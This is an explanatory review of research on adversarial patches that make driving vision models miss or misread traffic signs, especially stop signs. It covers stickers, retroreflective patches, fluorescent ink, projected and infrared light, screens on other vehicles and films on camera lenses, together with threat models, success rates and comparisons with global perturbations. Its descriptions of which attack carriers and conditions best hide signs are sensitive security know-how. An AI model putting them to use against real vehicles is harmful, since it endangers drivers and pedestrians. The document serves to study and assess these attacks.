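# Adversarial patches that hide traffic signs from driving models

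## How does a car read a traffic sign, and what does it mean to hide one?

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image, often a printed sticker, with a pattern computed to make a vision model err. Since 2017, researchers have tried such patterns on traffic signs, especially stop signs, and found that a vision model can miss a sign that human drivers read easily. How much this matters on the road depends on how the car's software uses camera images to decide when to brake.

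Traffic sign recognition (TSR), now a common feature, uses a camera to find traffic signs and report their meaning to the driver or the driving software. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for a security symposium held in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. They found direct evidence that at least 13 of the brands use a windshield camera for TSR, but found none for Chevrolet or Subaru. The count doesn't show how many cars of each brand have the function. Some cars only display the result as a dashboard icon, while others, including Teslas according to the paper, can react to the sign by themselves.

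A car depends on its camera alone to read traffic signs. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can confirm that a pedestrian or a truck is there, but Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that it cannot correct a camera's error about a sign.

### From camera frame to confidence score

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign's width in the camera image is s = fL/D, where L is the sign's real width, D its distance and f the camera's focal length, so that width doubles each time the distance halves. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car takes about 45 pictures of the sign on the way from 45 metres to 15. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) filmed German roads at 25 frames a second and got between about 5 and 250 images of a given sign. The distant images were coarse, and the near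 ones were prone to motion blur.

Each frame goes to a detector, a model that finds objects in a whole scene and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. Two families of detector recur throughout the research on sign attacks:

- YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced, predicts all boxes and labels in one pass of a single network. It is fast, and there have been many versions since.
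- Faster R-CNN, from Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, works in two stages. A first network proposes regions that probably contain some object (300 per image in the authors' tests), and a second stage labels each region or dismisses it as background.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe the one-pass design for YOLO v2. The model lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the image and predicts 5 boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 boxes per frame, nearly all of them around nothing in particular. For every box it outputs a position and size, a box confidence (roughly, the probability that the box contains an object at all) and a probability for each of 80 classes of object. The number that decides the sign's fate is a product:

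score = box confidence × probability of the most likely class

Redmon and colleagues defined box confidence a little more strictly, as the probability of an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A high score should therefore mean that the class is right and the box fits.

Suppose the best box around the stop sign has a confidence of 0.9 and gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.95. Its score is the product of the two, about 0.86. The software discards every box that scores below a fixed threshold. Eykholt and colleagues give 0.25 as the default for YOLO v2 but report using 0.1 in their own experiments. The lower threshold makes the sign harder to hide, because the attacker has to push the score below 0.1 instead of 0.25.

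A detector usually produces several boxes for a clearly visible sign, in neighbouring cells. A step called non-max suppression then keeps the box with the highest score and drops the others that overlap it heavily. Some recent versions skip this step because they produce a single box per object from the start. *YOLO26* (2026) analyses one of them and lists YOLOv10 (2024) as an earlier case. Skipping the step should make little difference to hiding a sign, because non-max suppression only removes boxes and cannot bring back a sign whose boxes have all scored below the threshold.

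A detector can report only the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. Researchers often use a ready-made YOLO or Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes this dataset, which contains 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects. The stop sign is the only traffic sign among COCO's labels, so a detector with this training can't detect any other. This is probably part of the reason so much of the evidence concerns stop signs.

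### From single frames to a driving decision

Driving software relies on a tracker, which links detections from successive frames into one lasting object even if the detector misses it in some frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group at Irvine, describes the usual rule. The tracker starts a track once the detector has found the object in H frames in a row, and deletes it only after the detector has missed the object in R frames in a row. H is 4 and R is 6 in Baidu's Apollo, an open platform for autonomous driving, while the values are 3 and 5 in Autoware.AI, another such platform. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tried a setting from the research literature with R at 40, which means that at 20 frames a second a sign must go undetected for two seconds before the tracker drops it.

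The planner takes over after the tracker and has to stop the car before the line. The braking distance is around 15 metres at 30 mph and around 20 metres at 35 mph, so a detection any closer than that is too late. The stretch of road that matters for a hiding attack therefore runs from where the detector would normally pick up the sign to where the car must brake.

One attacked sign in the 2023 paper shows how hard it is to hide a sign. The researchers printed a stop sign with an adversarial pattern from another group, filmed it from the road and ran YOLO v3 on the video. Between 20 and 25 metres, the detector found a clean sign in 80.1% of frames and the attacked one in 38.2%. Between 15 and 20 metres, the last stretch before the braking point at 30 mph, the rates were 100% and 90.4%. At a 90.4% detection rate, Apollo's rule gives any four frames about a two in three chance of starting a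 track, and any six frames less than a one in a million chance of deleting one. This calculation treats frames as independent, which is not quite true because neighbouring frames look alike. In the paper's simulation, the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

In the same measurements, YOLO v2 did not find the unaltered sign in any frame taken from more than 20 metres away, whereas Faster R-CNN found it in every frame out to 45 metres. A miss at 30 metres is therefore evidence of a patch's effect only if the same detector finds the unaltered sign at that distance.

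In a car where TSR only informs the driver, the last step is the dashboard, and the timing there follows the meaning of the sign. Wang and colleagues, in their study of commercial cars, saw a new speed limit appear only when the car was halfway past the sign, because that is where the limit begins to apply. A stop sign has to appear before the car passes it. Some production cars also keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position, a design called spatial memorization, which gives a single good frame far more weight than a tracker does. It is therefore worth keeping two levels apart: the model level, meaning the detector's output for single frames, and the system level, meaning what the whole vehicle function shows or does. (A vision-language driving model, which takes camera images, reasons in text and recommends or plans a driving action, has a different design again.)

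### Why a classifier cannot lose a sign

Much of the early research attacked classifiers rather than detectors. A classifier assigns one label to an image, such as a cropped picture of a sign. The standard dataset for sign classifiers is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). It contains 51,840 close crops of signs in 43 classes, which Stallkamp and colleagues cut from their road videos. In the 2011 competition using the benchmark, neural networks labelled the crops more accurately than the human test subjects did.

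A GTSRB classifier assigns every image one of 43 labels, and none of them means "no sign here", so a sticker can at most make it mistake one sign for another. A sign can be hidden only from a detector, which can return no detection. In a one-pass detector like YOLO, every box that might carry the sign has to score below the threshold. Faster R-CNN can miss the sign if its first stage fails to propose the region or its second stage labels the region as background. Many traffic sign recognition systems run a detector followed by a classifier, so a sign that the detector misses never reaches the classifier.

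In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues showed that posters and stickers on stop signs could make a classifier misclassify them as other signs. But when Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos, both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Their explanation was the cropping. The classifier had received a 32-by-32-pixel image, which they inferred had been cropped closely around the sign and resized, so the pattern always appeared at the same size and in the same place. A detector has to find its own box and never gets it exactly right. The pattern therefore appears at a slightly different position and scale in each frame, and it has to work in all of them. A detector also uses pixels from outside the box, so the pole and the street corner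 may still help it detect a sign whose face looks odd. Eykholt and colleagues add that the sign shifts from one grid cell to another as the car moves, and the attacker has to suppress a new set of boxes in each cell.

Lu and colleagues qualified their result with "currently" in the title, and it did not hold for long. They soon fooled a detector themselves by making large, conspicuous changes to the sign, and Eykholt's group did it with stickers in 2018. Their argument that detectors are difficult to fool has held up better than the result. A high success rate against a classifier of cropped signs is not evidence that a car would miss the sign.

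### Hiding, appearing and misclassification

These altered signs are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has modified to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The attacker leaves the model unchanged, and a physical attack alters only what is in front of the camera. Attacks on sign recognition have three possible goals.

After a hiding attack the model reports no sign where there is one, and a car that relies on it may drive over the stop line into crossing traffic. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, state the condition for a detector: either the box confidence or the probability of the class must drop below its threshold, and this must happen in most frames of the approach, if not all. (Eykholt's group calls the same thing a disappearance attack.)

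An appearing attack, the reverse of a hiding attack, makes the model detect a sign that is not there. The car may then brake hard on an open road with another vehicle close behind.

After a misclassification attack, the model detects the sign but classifies it as a different one. Pavlitska and colleagues show a 100 km/h sign that a model classified as a 40 km/h sign. A car that obeyed would drive at 40 km/h on a road where everyone else drives at 100.

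Misclassifying a sign can have the same effect on driving as hiding it. In the later experiment by Lu and colleagues, the detector still drew a box around the stop sign but labelled it as something else, such as a vase. The output then contains no sign, so nothing in it would make the planner stop the car.

### Hidden from the model, legible to people

Putting a bag over a stop sign or sawing through its post is a much easier way to make a car miss it than an adversarial patch. But then human drivers can't see the sign either, and may also run the junction. The vision model hasn't made a mistake, because there was no sign to read.

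An adversarial patch hides a stop sign from the model but not from people. The octagon, the colour and the word are still visible, so drivers stop as usual and only the model fails. Eykholt and colleagues made changes that anybody could see but kept them to shapes that resemble graffiti, which drivers have learned to ignore. Drivers are likely to report a missing stop sign, and a road crew will replace it, but a sign with two odd stickers on it could stay up for a long time because people can still read it.

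The effect of an adversarial pattern is harder to separate from simple obstruction in experiments than in the definition. A large enough sticker of any colour will lower a detector's score just by covering the letters, as dirt or snow would. Researchers can attribute a missed sign to the computed pattern only if a plain sticker of the same size, in the same place, leaves the sign detectable.

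## Who is the attacker, and where can the patch be placed?

How realistic a patch attack is depends on what the researchers assume the attacker can do. They set out these assumptions in a threat model, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, the limits on the attack, and how success is measured. The assumptions vary widely for traffic signs. In some studies, the attacker can touch the sign but never the car, while in another the attacker can reach the camera lens, perhaps through the supply chain.

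### Goal, knowledge, access, limits and success

An attacker may want to make all cars run a stop sign, which is the obvious goal, or may want something narrower. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one attacker who chooses when the attack happens, such as in the evening, and another who targets a single vehicle and wants all others to read the sign normally. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chahe, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which a driver who has to give way at a junction makes the other car see a stop sign where a different sign stands, and so crosses first.

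An attacker with white-box access knows the model's inner workings and can calculate how each change to the patch will change the output. Black-box attackers lack this knowledge, but some can still query the model by giving it images and seeing what it returns. Others must use a transfer attack, in which they compute the patch on their own model and hope it also works on the one in the car.

Yuan and colleagues call the black-box assumption highly realistic, because developers rarely disclose their models and even someone who buys the same car gets only the outputs. However, their search for a pattern uses the model's confidence score after each attempt, but a car's dashboard shows an icon at most. Against a real car, the attacker would probably need a transfer attack, which uses a pattern found on a different model and is less reliable. In the group's simulations with sign classifiers, 99%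 to 100% of attacks succeeded on the model used for the search, and 69% to 95% succeeded on other models.

An attacker may have access to the sign, the car or only the road nearby. Some attacks also need that access for longer than others. An attacker can put up a sticker and leave, but a projector has to stay in place for as long as the attack lasts.

Researchers usually cap the size of the patch, because a sticker that covers the whole sign would hide it without a computed pattern. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) limited each patch to a quarter of the area of the box around the sign. A patch on a public road must also avoid suspicion while it is up and keep working as the weather and light change. That study's outdoor light measurements were all made in clear weather.

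The attack success rate is the share of trials or frames in which the attack has its intended effect, but studies define that effect differently. Tsuruoka and colleagues count a success if the model misses or misreads the sign. Yuan and colleagues report hiding separately, and their simulations also require that the model read the sign correctly while the attack is off. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, take the signs that the detector found without a patch and count how many it misses with one.

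### Digital and physical patches

A digital patch replaces pixels in an image file or in the feed between camera and model. A physical patch is a real object or an area of light that the camera has to photograph along with the rest of the scene.

To use a digital patch on a moving car, the attacker would need to alter the car's image data. Someone with that much control could erase the sign from each frame or delete the detection itself, and wouldn't need an adversarial pattern, so digital patches are useful mostly for testing models.

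A physical patch loses detail before its image reaches the model. Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and the camera's exposure changes the colours again. Distance removes even more detail. With the camera that Tsuruoka and colleagues used in 2025, a 30-inch stop sign is about 40 pixels wide at 45 metres and 120 pixels wide at 15 metres. A patch a quarter as wide as the sign is only about 10 pixels wide at 45 metres, too few for fine detail. From 30 degrees to the side, the pattern also looks 13% narrower.

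An earlier paper by the same group allows a direct comparison of the two settings. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches*, tested patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. They photographed a stop sign at night under a headlight and chose positions for the patches using a photograph taken from 5 metres. They then either painted the patches into the photographs or stuck real ones on the sign. The detector was a small version of YOLO v3. These are the shares of photographs in which it missed the sign:

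| Distance | Patches added to the photograph | Patches on the real sign | Real sign without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 m | 80% | 90% | 15% |
| 7 m | 100% | 50% | 45% |

The paper's abstract gives the result as 100% in simulation and at most 90% in physical trials, but these figures come from different distances. At 7 metres, where the simulation reached 100%, real patches raised the miss rate only from 45% to 50%. If the physical test used 20 photographs per setting, as the digital one did, that increase is one photograph. At 3 metres the simulation underestimated the physical result, so a digital result isn't a reliable upper limit on a physical one.

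All three distances are also much shorter than the roughly 15 metres a car needs to brake from 30 mph. The headlight and camera were level with the centre of the sign, unlike on an ordinary car. The trial is good evidence that the optical effect exists, but it provides little evidence about whether a car would stop.

Other studies found gaps of very different sizes between simulated and physical results. Chahe and colleagues' patches, optimised for display on a screen, worked in simulation but had a success rate of zero on a real screen. The researchers got them to work by training a small network to reproduce how the screen's colours look through the camera. Zolfi and colleagues found hardly any gap, but their physical test used a webcam filming a computer monitor, which leaves out most of the difficulties of a real road.

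Digital tests are still useful because researchers can repeat them hundreds of times and include controls. In the 2025 retroreflective study, simulated patches defeated a Faster R-CNN detector trained on one dataset of American signs in 100% of cases, but defeated another Faster R-CNN trained on a different dataset in only 5%. Patches of random size and position, under the same size limit, succeeded in 1% of cases against either detector. The controls show that the attack's success depended on the patches' placement, and the gap between the detectors shows that the weakness was specific to one trained model, not the Faster R-CNN design. Digital tests can't show whether the pattern still works once a camera captures it, or how the rest of the car responds when the detector misses a sign in a frame.

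### Patches on the sign itself

A printed sticker is the simplest way to put a patch on a sign. The attacker needs only one visit and no equipment afterwards, but the sticker stays visible to everyone, day and night. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tries to make it less noticeable by moving the pattern to the sign's edge, since drivers look mainly at the symbol in the middle. It tests the attack on a dataset of sign images with four recognition networks, and also tests whether attacks made for one model work on others.

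Retroreflective patches are designed to be as convenient as stickers but harder to notice. The patch matches the colour of the sign beneath it, so it blends in by day. At night it reflects the headlight beam back towards the car, and the camera records a bright shape on the sign. In the 2025 study, 50 people rated signs on a five-point scale, with higher scores for signs that looked less natural. Unaltered signs scored 1.81, signs with retroreflective patches mostly scored between 1.71 and 2.29, and signs with earlier kinds of adversarial patch scored between 3.69 and 4.19.

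The same study includes a driving test at more useful distances. The researchers mounted a camera behind the windscreen of a Toyota, drove towards a patched stop sign at 5, 15 and 25 km/h, five times in all, and ran YOLOv5 on the video. Between 35 and 50 metres, the detector missed or misread the sign in 95% to 100% of frames. Between 15 and 20 metres, the rate fell to 45% to 74%, depending on speed, so the detector still identified the sign correctly in roughly a quarter to a half of frames. A tracker that needs only a few detections in a row might well pick up the sign at that range, though later than it should.

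These patches need low light. Attacks on the stop sign succeeded 41.5% of the time at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux (about 20 minutes before sunset) and 100% at 530 lux. The group also reports an effect on two production cars, but with a speed limit sign rather than a stop sign.

Yuan and colleagues used fluorescent ink, which is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow. The attacker paints the sign in advance and later switches on a lamp by the roadside, or shines one from a vehicle close to the target. For the outdoor tests, the researchers placed the lamp 2 metres from the sign, filmed with the dashcam of a Tesla Model Y, and ran research models on the video instead of using the Tesla's own sign recognition.

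At 200 lux, which is dimmer than a typical office, the ink hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 91.59% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 87.81%. The effect faded quickly as the surroundings got brighter:

| Ambient light | Hidden from YOLO v3 | Hidden from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 91.59% | 87.81% |
| 500 lux | 83.64% | 80.09% |
| 1,000 lux | 69.19% | 64.91% |
| 2,000 lux | 53.81% | 48.43% |
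| 3,000 lux | 31.48% | 25.92% |

Direct sunlight is more than ten times brighter than the light in the last row, so this too is an attack for dusk and night. The 98.31% in the paper's abstract refers to attacks that make a model see a sign that isn't there or misread one that is, not to hiding. The tests at different driving speeds, up to 15 km/h, also cover only those two goals.

*The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of this research, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Its project page illustrates the intended effect on a stop sign: when the lamp is on, the model no longer detects the sign, but the driver can still read the word.

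### Patches made of light

A projector can put a pattern on a sign without anyone touching it. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which proposes a defence, describes such light patches as easier to deploy and harder to notice than stickers or graffiti. Yuan and colleagues disagree: they put the price of the projector in an earlier attack at $1,500 to about $44,000 and note that people can easily trace visible light to its source. Tsuruoka and colleagues add that light and laser attacks require large equipment and an attacker within 25 metres of the sign.

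The critics seem to have the stronger argument. A projected pattern leaves nothing on the sign afterwards, but during the attack somebody has to keep a powered device pointed at the sign from close by.

An attacker can avoid a visible beam by using infrared light. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) uses infrared laser reflections that people cannot see but that image sensors without an infrared filter pick up. Yuan and colleagues object that most commercial cameras have such a filter, which would make the attack easy to counter. Whether the attack would work depends on the camera in the particular car, so an attacker would have to find out first. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports success rates averaging over 90% in almost all the camera positions it tried, and includes drives past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h. These rates are for targeted attacks, which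 try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, so they don't measure how often the sign is hidden.

An attacker can also target the camera without touching the sign. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes projecting patterns into the lens from a distance. The attack exploits lens flare and automatic exposure, and can create false objects or change how real ones look.

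### Patches on another vehicle

Chahe and colleagues put the patch on a screen on another vehicle, so the attacker doesn't need access to the sign or the target car. This is difficult because the pattern has to change how the detector reads a sign elsewhere in the picture, even while both cars move. To handle the movement, the researchers prepared several patches and displayed whichever suited the current distances.

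The experiment used two small robot cars, one with a seven-inch screen on its side, and gave the attacker white-box access. The attacker tried to make the detector report a stop sign in place of another sign. Over roughly 1,000 frames per sign type, this succeeded in 39.9% of frames for a "go straight" sign, 27.4% for a turn sign and 18.0% for a pedestrian sign. A single unchanging patch on the screen did somewhat worse, at 15% to 30%, and printed patches succeeded in 1% to 3% of frames. With no patch displayed, the detector never made this error.

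These numbers show that a patch can affect a sign it doesn't touch, at least for a known model and a small course, but they aren't evidence about hiding signs. It is harder to determine whether a screen on a real vehicle could make a stop sign disappear at 30 metres, because the picture would also contain much more traffic.

### Patches on the camera lens

A patch on the camera lens travels with the car and can affect every sign the car passes. Zolfi and colleagues designed a translucent film with a few blurry coloured spots to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 while leaving other objects detectable. They assumed the attacker had white-box access to the model and direct access to the lens.

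For the physical test they printed the film, stuck it on a webcam and played driving videos on a monitor. The detector then missed 42.27% of the stop signs that it had found without the film. It missed 21.54% of the other objects, such as cars and pedestrians, which means that it kept nearly 80% of them. A film with randomly chosen spots provides the control:

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
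|---|---|---|
| Computed spots | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random spots | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Any spots on the lens would therefore produce about half of the headline figure, and the computed pattern accounts for the other 22 percentage points. Random spots also do nearly as much harm to the detection of other objects. In most scenes the detector did eventually find the stop sign, but very late, which would leave a car little time to respond. That delay may matter more for driving than the overall share of missed signs.

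The film also transferred to other detectors to some extent. In digital tests, average precision, a summary of how many signs a detector finds and how many of its detections are right, fell from 94.31% to 54.53% for Faster R-CNN and from 81.54% to 57.36% for YOLO v2. The group also showed that a plain red film with no adversarial pattern, placed over a Tesla Model X's front camera, could hide a stop sign from the car's driver assistance.

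Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, reports that a group from Munich presented a "Perspective-Shift Attack" in August 2026, in which the attacker places a specific tape over a car's camera or lidar. Laskov points out that both sensors can be reached from outside the car and that owners seldom check them. The short post gives no success rates and does not mention traffic signs, so it supports only the point that an attacker can get to the sensors.

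| Carrier | Access the attacker needs | What people can see | Signs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sticker | One visit to the sign | The sticker, at all times | One |
| Retroreflective patch | One visit to the sign | Very little by day; a reflection at night, mainly from the direction of the headlights | One |
| Fluorescent ink | A visit to the sign, then a lamp close to it | Almost nothing until the lamp is on, then a glow | One |
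| Projected visible light | A projector near the sign | The pattern and the beam, while on | One at a time |
| Infrared light | A light source near the sign and a camera without an effective filter | No visible light, but possibly the equipment | One at a time |
| Screen on another vehicle | A vehicle in the camera's view | The screen and its pattern | Signs in view near that vehicle |
| Film on the lens | The target car's camera | The film, on close inspection | All signs of the chosen kind that the car meets |

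### Why not just remove the sign?

An attacker who only wants to cause a crash at a junction would do better to remove the sign, because removal works in any weather and requires no knowledge of any model. A patch makes sense only for an attacker who wants something that removal can't provide.

A patch gives the attacker some deniability. After a crash, people would blame a missing sign, but they would suspect the car if the sign were still standing and witnesses could read it. The patch is usually still on the sign, though, and a computed pattern or ink that glows under a lamp is harder to pass off as ordinary vandalism than a stolen sign. The 50 people in the retroreflective study judged how natural signs looked, which is a much easier test to pass than an investigator's search for the cause of a crash.

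A better reason to use a patch is that it affects only cars that rely on a camera, which would suit someone who wants to discredit a manufacturer or harm a particular passenger. The carrier determines how precisely the attacker can choose a target. A sticker affects any car with a susceptible model, and any car's headlights activate a retroreflective patch. Yuan and colleagues singled out one vehicle on a closed road by switching on the lamp as it passed, but they tested making the model misread a sign, not miss it. The attack also failed while the vehicle was still far from the sign, which is when a car should be preparing to brake for a stop sign.

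A film on the lens targets a single car. Anyone who can reach the lens could also cover it, but the camera would then detect almost nothing, so the car or its owner would be likely to notice. In tests by Zolfi and colleagues, a plain red film hid more than twice as many stop signs as the computed one, but it also hid most other objects. An attacker who uses the computed film accepts hiding fewer stop signs so that the camera still seems to work.

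The remaining advantage is control over timing. With a lamp, projector or screen, the attacker can hide a sign for a few seconds and then let it return to normal, so a later inspection may find nothing wrong. This requires equipment at the scene, and an ultraviolet lamp has to be close because air absorbs and scatters its light. The invisible ink also became slightly more noticeable over five days of observation.

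An attacker who leaves a patch unattended has little control over which cars it affects. To target a particular car, the attacker needs access to it beforehand or equipment nearby when it arrives.

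## Why is a local patch a different class of attack from a global perturbation?

Most research on adversarial examples before 2017 assumed that the attacker makes a global perturbation, which may alter every pixel of the image but only slightly. A sticker on a stop sign completely changes one small area and leaves the rest of the image alone. This difference affects who can carry out the attack, and it means that a model hardened against faint noise can still fail when someone puts a sticker on a sign.

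### What each attacker may change

A computer stores a colour image as a long list of numbers, x, with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1. The global attacker adds a list of changes, d:

x′ = x + d, where no entry of d is larger than ε in size

The pixel values of the attacked image x′ must also stay between 0 and 1. Researchers often set the limit ε at 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

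The patch attacker submits a different image:

x′ = (1 − m) * x + m * p

Here * multiplies the lists entry by entry. The mask m is 1 inside a small region and 0 everywhere else, so the formula keeps the original image outside the region and puts the patch p inside it. The attacker can give the patch any valid colours and is limited only by the size of the region and, in some studies, its position.

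*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states both rules for driving models. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) applies both to traffic signs, with patches that cover about 5% of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) still defines a patch the same way.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) points out that traditional attacks add noise to the picture, while a patch replaces part of it. With added noise, the result still depends on the original picture, whereas the pixels inside a patch are the same whatever it covers.

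### Which change is larger?

Researchers measure an attack's size with a norm, which reduces all its pixel changes to a single number. Four norms are common, and which of two attacks is larger can depend on the norm.

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. A global perturbation with a limit of 8/255 can change all of them by up to that amount. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels changes only 1,200 values, or 2.4%, but can change each by up to 1.

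| Norm | What it measures | Global perturbation, at most | Patch, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values change | 49,152 | 1,200 |
| L1 | The sum of the sizes of all changes | about 1,542 | 1,200 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | about 6.96 | about 34.6 |
| L-infinity | The largest single change | about 0.03 | 1 |

The patch is about five times as large as the global perturbation when measured by L2, because squaring gives a few big changes more weight than many tiny ones. The global perturbation is slightly larger by L1. The patch figures are upper limits that depend on the picture, because a value can change by a full 1 only if it starts at 0 or 1. The patch's L2 size is at most about 17.3 on a mid-grey background.

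Patch attacks and global perturbations permit different sets of images, and neither set contains the other. Turning a single white pixel black breaks the global limit, and brightening the whole image by one step breaks the patch limit. Only changes that are both faint and confined to a small region satisfy both limits.

The sets of permitted images also have different shapes. The average of two permitted global perturbations is also permitted, but averaging an image with a patch in the left corner and one with a patch in the right corner gives an image with two half-transparent patches, which the rules forbid. An attacker can therefore improve a global perturbation in many small steps, but computing a patch also requires choosing one of 109 × 109 = 11,881 positions. A defender has to consider all of them.

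A defender can't deal with patches just by raising ε. To cover every possible patch, ε would have to be 1, and the set of allowed images would then include every image, such as a clear photograph of a different sign. No model could give the right answer for all of those. An L2 limit has a milder form of the same problem. A limit of 34.6 covers the patch but also permits changing every image value by about 40 brightness steps, which is heavy, visible noise.

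### The first reusable patches

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that people not notice the change. They computed a single patch over many images, with random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence once the patch, printed as a sticker, was on the table beside the banana.

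*PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits Brown and colleagues with the first adversarial patch attack, although earlier attacks had also confined changes to small areas. Brown and colleagues cite spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and the stop sign stickers of Evtimov's group, which were made for a particular face or sign. The patch from Brown and colleagues did not depend on the scene, so one person could compute it and others could print it.

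In the main, digital tests, the researchers pasted patches at random places into 400 test images for each patch size and measured how often five classifiers gave the target label. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective, so the result was not just due to adding a toaster to the scene. They also tried the printed patch on a commercial image recognition app, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

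Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) developed a similar attack at about the same time in *LaVAN* (short for "localized and visible adversarial noise"). By their reading, the patches of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of an image to work in about 90% of white-box conditions. They wanted to know how small a patch could be and still work without covering the main object. They used a 42-by-42-pixel patch, about 2% of a 299-by-299 image, and placed it near a corner.

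They tried two versions of the noise. One could take values outside the valid range, which the researchers compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. The other had to stay within the range of a normal image. They computed patches for 14 target labels and put each in the bottom right corner of 100 new images:

| Result | Values outside the valid range | Valid values only |
|---|---|---|
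| The model no longer gives its original label | 100% | 78.9% |
| The model gives the target label | 89% | 74.1% |
| The model gives the target label with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |

Only the right-hand column meets the patch constraint, since no sticker can be brighter than white. Even so, a patch covering only 2% of the picture, away from the object, changed the label almost four times in five. But the attacker knew the model, and nobody printed these patches.

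### Visibility, printing and reuse

A global perturbation of 8/255 is hard to see even when the altered image is compared with the original, but a patch is in plain view. Brown and colleagues argue that this visibility often doesn't matter, because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and people who notice the patch may dismiss it as art, much as drivers ignore graffiti on a sign.

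An imperceptible perturbation is also of little use to an attacker who can't apply it. To perturb the whole camera image, the attacker would have to alter the sky and the road as well as the sign. *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on detectors, calls this infeasible for webcams and autonomous vehicles. Global perturbations and digital patches both require access to the car's image data, so Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) leave both out of their survey, *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*.

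A faint change can be printed if it is confined to one object. Brown and colleagues cite two earlier successes: printed adversarial photographs that still fooled classifiers under different lighting, and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. But a change of 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness range, so a small colour error or a little blur can erase it. *Local Gradients Smoothing* states more generally that ordinary added noise loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes. A patch can use the full contrast between black and white, so more of its pattern survives printing and photography.

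Whether a patch can be reused depends on how the attacker computes it, though reusability is often presented as part of what a patch is. When Karmon and colleagues computed noise for one image and one position, shifting it by a single pixel restored the correct label. The noise also failed on other images unless they copied a border of the original picture along with it. The patch became reusable only when they computed it over many images and positions.

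Global perturbations can also be reused. *UniAda* (2026) computes one perturbation for a whole driving record and applies it to models that predict steering and acceleration. Modas and colleagues distinguish perturbations made for one image, for every image of one class (such as all stop signs) and for any image. Both local and global attacks can belong to any of these groups. A patch still has an advantage because it replaces what it covers. It looks the same on every sign, so the attacker only has to allow for changes in its surroundings and in the view.

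### How a small region affects a distant prediction

Many vision models are convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. A value in the first layer might depend on a square of 3 by 3 pixels. A value in the second layer combines 3 by 3 values from the first, so it depends on 5 by 5 pixels. This area, called the receptive field, keeps growing in later layers, and it grows faster in most networks because they also shrink the image along the way. In a deep detector, the receptive field of an output can be far larger than the box around a sign. This lets the model use the sign's surroundings, but it also lets a patch outside the box interfere with detection.

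A simplified calculation shows why a small region may be enough. Suppose a sign's score were a weighted sum of all the values in the 128 by 128 image, and each attacker changed every value it could, as far as allowed, in the direction that lowers the score. If all weights were equal, the global attacker could lower the score by up to 1,542 times the weight and the patch attacker by up to 1,200 times, matching the L1 sizes given earlier. The patch attacker would therefore do equally well if the weights under the patch were about 1.3 times the average. A patch on the sign should easily meet that condition, since the sign's own pixels matter most to its score. Real networks are not weighted sums, so this is only a rough guide.

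Brown and colleagues suggest that a patch fools a classifier by being more conspicuous to the network than any real object. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so in their account the network learns to label the most conspicuous object.

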